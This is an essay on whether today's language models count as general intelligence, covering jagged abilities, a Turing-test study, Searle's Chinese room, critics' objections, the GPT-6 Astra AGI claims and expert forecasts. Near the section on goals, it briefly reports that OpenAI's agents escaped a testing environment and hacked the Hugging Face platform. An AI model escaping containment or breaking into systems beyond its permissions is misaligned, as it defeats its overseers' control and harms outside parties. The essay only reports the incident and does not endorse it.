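Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should expect an uneven profile like this. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when it covers a wider range of both. But they see no neutral way to decide how much each goal or environment should count.

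Suppose a model scores 95 in mathematics and 20 in office work, while a person scores 40 and 90. If the two skills count equally, the person leads 65 to 57.5. If mathematics counts for three-quarters of the total, the model leads by about 76 to 53. Neither weighting is more correct, so which of them is more intelligent overall depends on the weighting chosen.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that combines superhuman skills with subhuman deficits. She warns that anyone who expects AI to become like us before it surpasses us may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI strange, and acknowledge that both words are relative to us. An intelligence can also be familiar in what it does but strange in how it does it.

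They argue that an odd failure therefore doesn't disprove general intelligence. Their main example is software that labels pictures, which can mistake one object for another after changes too small for people to see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such software was responding consistently to features that are in the images but invisible to us, though critics have taken its mistakes as proof that it never learned what the objects were. Optical illusions fool people in a similar way, and nobody concludes from them that humans lack general intelligence.

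The same reasoning applies to good results, so a high IQ score doesn't prove that a machine has general intelligence.

Both conclusions seem right for a single test or a narrow group of tests, which is all that Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim. They are a weaker response to a result like the one from *OSWorld 2.0*. If generality is the range of goals a system can achieve, then failing four-fifths of a varied set of office tasks is direct evidence of a limited range, whereas optical illusions rarely prevent people from doing such tasks.

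Their objection to a single scale also depends on how closely abilities correlate. They say that one number discards a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, but models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. A single number can therefore predict fairly well how a model will rank on the next benchmark, though it can still hide a serious weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested new models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

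Some comparisons don't depend on how the subjects are weighted. If the model in the example improved to 95 in office work as well, it would beat the person under any weighting. The lack of a neutral scale matters only while each is better than the other at something.

### Whether the weakest abilities are catching up

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects the unevenness to stop mattering much soon. In remarks that R&D World reported in 2026, he said that AGI would arrive within a couple of years and would still be jagged, but that its "floor", the level of its weakest abilities, would be high enough for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

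Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept that machines' weakest abilities will improve, but they predict that people will keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more pessimistic, and told an audience in October 2025 that the failures are structural because such systems often go wrong on material unlike what they trained on. Some of his examples, such as a picture with five hands when the user had asked for three, may already be out of date, but his claim about unfamiliar material doesn't depend on them.

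The strongest evidence that models' weakest abilities are improving comes from tasks they recently did very badly. OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, even if a change in the choice of tasks explains part of the increase. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 per cent to well over half in six months. Faster progress on average is weaker evidence, because scores combined into one index can rise quickly while the worst of them hardly move. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

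The blogger Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, a fault he thought earlier models had overcome. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most users' reactions were also negative. If he is right, a new model can get worse at one ability while improving at others, and a system's weakest abilities do not necessarily improve with every release.

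In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to calculate how quickly the length of real research tasks that agents could do at an 80 per cent success rate grew between June and October. The growth was far slower than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because software can grade them. His comparison counts against the forecasts more than against Brockman, because the length of tasks agents could do still grew.

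### What would settle it

We can't use most published scores to tell which of the two views is right, because they are percentages and can't go above 100. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 has almost no room to rise, so any gain in its office-work score will narrow the gap between the two, even if its mathematical ability is growing faster.

The choice of tests creates the opposite problem, because models will always seem to have a glaring weakness as long as people replace the tests that models pass with ones that they fail. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on a version of the original OSWorld, where the typical task takes a person about two minutes. Researchers then wrote longer and harder tasks, and it completed 20.6 per cent of them. People would also seem very uneven if somebody chose tests by looking for human failures.

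A fair comparison would start with a random sample of the work people do, drawn before anyone knew how models would perform on it. Ordinary workers and each new model would attempt the same tasks, with the same information and tools. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles and measures of jaggedness that could be used in this comparison. The most useful figure would be the share of tasks on which the model does worse than a typical worker.

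Suppose that share is 300 tasks in 1,000 this year. If unevenness is temporary, the share should fall steadily, perhaps to 150 next year and 75 the year after, and just as fast in a new sample that developers have never seen. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, it should level off well above zero, with people still ahead on some tasks however much the model improves on the rest. If the share fell only in the original sample, that would mean developers were fixing known weaknesses one at a time.

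The sample would have to include physical work and jobs that last for months, since an afternoon's test at a computer would leave out dexterity and most of continual learning. It would also help to know what each model had trained on. If a weak ability improved without special training, that would be good evidence for Brockman's side, because it would suggest that a model's weakest abilities improve along with the rest.

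## Whether current systems already count as general intelligence

A system that can solve research mathematics but can't reliably file an expenses claim is hard to classify. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that the best LLMs still have general intelligence. The four authors work in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning.

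They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. It requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence in each. They set aside the view that even people lack general intelligence. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People are the standard example of general intelligence.
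2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. LLMs now provide the same kinds of evidence, and often more than we demand of a person.
4. The best explanation is that LLMs have general intelligence too.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they use.

| Level | Evidence | Do LLMs meet it? |
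|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

Few people reach the third level, so Chen and colleagues don't require it. They also say general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability. Einstein could not do everything, but nobody concludes he lacked general intelligence. They add that speed, efficiency and profitability may result from intelligence but don't define it.

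These exclusions are reasonable, but the third step of the argument is weaker than it looks. Slight evidence is enough for a person because human abilities are correlated. The results on long office tasks show that an LLM's abilities aren't correlated in the same way, so it may be fair to require more evidence from a machine than from a person.

### GPT-4.5 in the Turing test

The best evidence for the first level comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human witness and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to say which was the human. Each participant played four games as interrogator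 and four as the human witness.

Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. They later ran a 15-minute version with new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

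| Machine | Given a character to play? | Time limit | Interrogator chose the machine as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |

Interrogators who could not tell the machine from a person would identify it as the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Turing had predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 met that threshold even when it was not playing a character, as interrogators were then right only 64 per cent of the time.

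This is poor evidence of general intelligence, because the 73 and 36 per cent figures come from the same model, and instructions to use slang did not make it better at reasoning. The interrogators' questions also tested a narrow range of abilities. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Ignorance of something an AI would know was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Some people judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

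Jones and Bergen reply that a model can't win by style alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person in a direct comparison. That is a good reason to credit GPT-4.5 with considerable social skill. But they also suggest that the test measures how closely a model resembles what interrogators expect of people. The argument that current systems are generally intelligent therefore has to depend mostly on the expert level.

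### The Chinese room

Many critics accept that LLMs give good answers but deny that LLMs understand them. The best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to choose which characters to pass out. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle argued that a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

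A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised rules might amount to a second mind, whose understanding the man could not share.

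Searle's example also leads us to picture a process far simpler than a real one. An LLM does roughly two calculations per adjustable number for each token. A person doing one calculation a second would need about 500 years to produce one token of Llama 3.1 8B's reply. Our intuitions about a man with a book may be unreliable at that scale, though this doesn't show that he was wrong.

The philosopher Ali Hasan points out, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that Chen and colleagues do not directly address the Chinese room argument. They do address the related complaint that LLMs lack a model of the world, answering that such a model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. Searle would say that the man in the room could also give correct predictions without understanding them.

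Whether Searle's Chinese room argument matters here depends on the definition of general intelligence. Searle stipulated that the room answers every question as well as a native speaker, so the argument is no evidence that machines lack general intelligence if that means the ability to do cognitive tasks. If general intelligence requires understanding in Searle's sense, no test of performance could show that a machine has it.

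### Reasoning from behaviour to intelligence

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, uses another imaginary machine to argue against inferring intelligence from behaviour. In his comment on Daily Nous, he describes a giant table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed message. The table could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent, and the credit for its replies would belong to whoever wrote them.

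The table could never exist, because there are about 10^143 possible 100-character messages using only letters and spaces, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin says this doesn't matter, because the example shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He is right that they don't, but Chen and colleagues are offering an explanation of the evidence, and an explanation can be the best one available without being guaranteed. The table's size rules it out as a rival explanation of any real machine's answers.

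Maudlin's other point, which is harder to rebut, is that we should use everything we know about how an answer was produced. We accept fruit in a shop as real after a glance, but would look more closely if we knew that somebody had been making convincing fakes. By the same reasoning, information about an LLM's internal workings should count as evidence. So far, that evidence partly favours the machine. When Claude worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used an intermediate step for Texas, which a table of replies would not contain.

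Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that our knowledge of how LLMs work is decisive evidence that they aren't intelligent. Chen and colleagues compare the outputs of people and LLMs as if both were black boxes, a symmetry Vannacci calls "fictitious". We don't fully know how the human mind works, and our concept of intelligence comes from it. But engineers built LLMs to predict tokens statistically, and he thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour. In his view, showing that a machine is intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain what it does.

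No machine that obeys the laws of physics could meet that standard. People would also fail it once neuroscientists had worked out how the brain produces behaviour, but it would be strange to conclude that they were no longer intelligent. "Token prediction" also describes what developers trained the network to do, without explaining how the network does it. Researchers had to run experiments to find out how Claude adds 36 and 59. An explanation at that level might include estimating, remembering or reasoning, so it would be compatible with the claim that the system is intelligent.

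### Feser on real and simulated intelligence

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) makes a broader objection in a post on his blog, *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He says the definition in the *Nature* article is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just those that require intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too loose to separate intelligence from imitation. A miner who defined gold as a yellow metal could not use that definition to prove he had found gold, because pyrite is yellow too.

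Feser defines intelligence as the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. In his view, skill in mathematics or language results from intelligence but isn't part of what it is. He argues that we already know computers lack intelligence, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. He compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks we know aren't real magic, however good they are, because we know what kind of methods magicians use.

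Feser's criticism of the definition is fair. The *Nature* article doesn't say what makes a task cognitive, which causes problems when it discusses bodies. His comparison with magic is weaker. A magician only appears to saw someone in half, but a program that seems to prove a theorem has produced a proof that mathematicians can check and use. Feser can say that the program doesn't understand its proof, but that argument rests on his claim about symbols and meaning, not on the comparison with magic.

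Feser's reasoning also seems to show that brains don't understand anything, because brain cells, too, respond to physical signals and not to meanings. He can avoid this conclusion because he doesn't think human intellect is purely physical. Readers who think it is will need another reason to treat brains and computers differently.

One of Feser's readers asked whether there was anything a machine could never do because it lacks real intelligence. If there is, researchers can test whether machines fail at it. Otherwise, Feser could agree with Chen and colleagues about everything machines will ever achieve and still disagree about whether to call it intelligence.

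### Bodies, goals, recall and strange mistakes

Other objections concern things that people have and LLMs seem to lack, such as a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech in his later life. But Hawking grew up with a working body, so his case doesn't show that someone could become intelligent without one.

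In another comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story found a deeper inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, but they reject the demand for physical skill as biased towards people. If controlling one's hands is a cognitive task, as the difficulty of programming robots suggests, their definition includes it. The radio alien would be intelligent, but its intelligence would be less general than ours by that definition.

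They accept that LLMs don't set goals of their own and usually act only when a user asks. They think this doesn't matter, and compare an LLM to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers every question correctly but never speaks first. Will Conner objects, also on Daily Nous, that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively.

Working out what to do next is clearly part of intelligence, but choosing what to want may not be. An accountant who does whatever the firm asks isn't less intelligent for it, but one who can't cope when a client's records are missing is less useful and perhaps less able. AI agents do set themselves intermediate goals, sometimes unwelcome ones. The Australian magazine Information Age mentions in its report on Astra that OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging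 Face.

Some critics complain that LLMs only recall and recombine their training text. If that were true, LLMs would have to fail on truly new problems, so Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against this strong version of the complaint. A weaker version is that LLMs can fill gaps between known examples but can't go beyond them. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a thread on a philosophy blog, replies that this distinction breaks down for data as complex as language, where almost any new input lies outside the range of the examples. Another contributor thinks the limit is real but notes that most human work, including science, stays within it.

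Mathematics provides the best test cases, though they need checking. The same thread quotes a paper from early 2026 on Erdős problems, which reports that four earlier AI solutions, announced as new, were already in the literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 article answered another problem, though its authors didn't seem to realise they had solved it. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the reply in *Nature* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, cites the mathematician Terence Tao's view that such results mainly come from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques. That limits the originality of those proofs, but mathematicians also recombine techniques, and finding a combination that works takes intelligence.

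Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that LLMs make things up by noting that people have false memories and biases too. Elisa Freschi replies on Daily Nous that LLMs make different kinds of mistakes than people do. This is true, but an odd mistake doesn't show that an ability is missing, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue about strange intelligence.

It matters more whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even if the material included warnings about uncertainty. This failing seriously weakens a claim of general competence because it affects every subject. Developers can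 measure it and may be able to reduce it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing Legg and Hutter, also argue that AGI originally required flexible and reliable performance in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues weaken the term's meaning. But Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, sets no threshold for AGI, so it can't show whether LLMs have reached it.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

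The argument moved from journals to company announcements when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and that people might later decide this model had started it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make his claim false. His post didn't define AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that he had already said in March that AGI had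 been achieved, by the standard of whether an AI could build a $1 billion company. If that earlier claim was correct, Astra was not the first AGI.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He may well be right, but one such failure would not settle whether Astra is generally intelligent, because an eight-year-old can also do things that some highly intelligent adults can't.

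OpenAI has published more than one definition of AGI, and Astra's status differs between them. OpenAI's own records of research work are evidence against Astra meeting the economic definition in the company's charter, since its agents still needed human help with most of the longer tasks. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks which humans this means, at what, and with what tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before the launch, but also said it was "sort of" here.

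### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and journal on the subject, assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. It found that no test is generally accepted. Astra has done very well at mathematics and ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI reported that it scored 41 to 59 per cent on several demanding tests of agentic work. The Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game.

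It did the same for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something that its designers can't explain by its design. That test is seriously flawed today because developers can't explain most of what an LLM does, so a machine could pass just because they understand it badly. Other proposals include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine with a body must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines must do the jobs that people are paid for. The Society notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on several of the proposed dimensions.

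It also shows why the abilities of different systems shouldn't be added together. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to verify it. Even if the proof is correct, it isn't evidence that Astra could have found it. A chess program and a translation program don't make up one general intelligence just because the same company owns both.

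Marcus prefers ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on for a bet at the end of 2024. Both men count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. In comments quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Astra's results at games and proofs suggest progress on the last two, but the bet requires success with nearly any game and any proof.

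Other tasks on the list are much harder, such as writing a Pulitzer-level book or making a Nobel-level discovery. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and that Marcus had earlier helped write the definition behind the AGI Score, which only requires a machine to match a well-educated adult. The objection is fair, because most people will never write such a book or make such a discovery. A system could fail three or more of the ten tasks and still have abilities as broad as any person's.

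Researchers who use older definitions disagree just as widely. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the LLMs of the time were early examples of AGI, much as the ENIAC of 1945 was an early general-purpose computer. They meant breadth of ability, and ENIAC was general even though it was slow and unreliable. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and need far less computing power. Chen and colleagues say that such efficiency is not required. Astra could meet one of these definitions and fail the other even if everyone agreed about what it can do.

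### What experts forecast

Surveys show how widely experts share these views, though expert agreement doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked for forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June.

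| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| AI Impacts | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | When will machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers? | 50% chance by 2116 |
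| FRI | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% chance, with a median date of 2050 |

The AAAI survey asked whether scaling up existing methods would produce AGI, though its result is often quoted as a verdict on LLMs. A respondent could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon from new methods. The survey didn't ask respondents to classify any particular system, and developers have since changed their methods, particularly by training models to reason at length.

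The answers to the two AI Impacts questions depend so much on wording that neither date deserves much confidence. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The survey assigned respondents to the questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. People may think of separate, well-defined tasks when they read the first question and of a surgeon or a head teacher when they read the second.

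FRI's experts answered before Astra's release. Their median date for AGI was 2050, close to the median of 2047 from FRI's superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The definition behind them is also very demanding, because it requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No human has ever met that standard, but almost every adult has general intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it.
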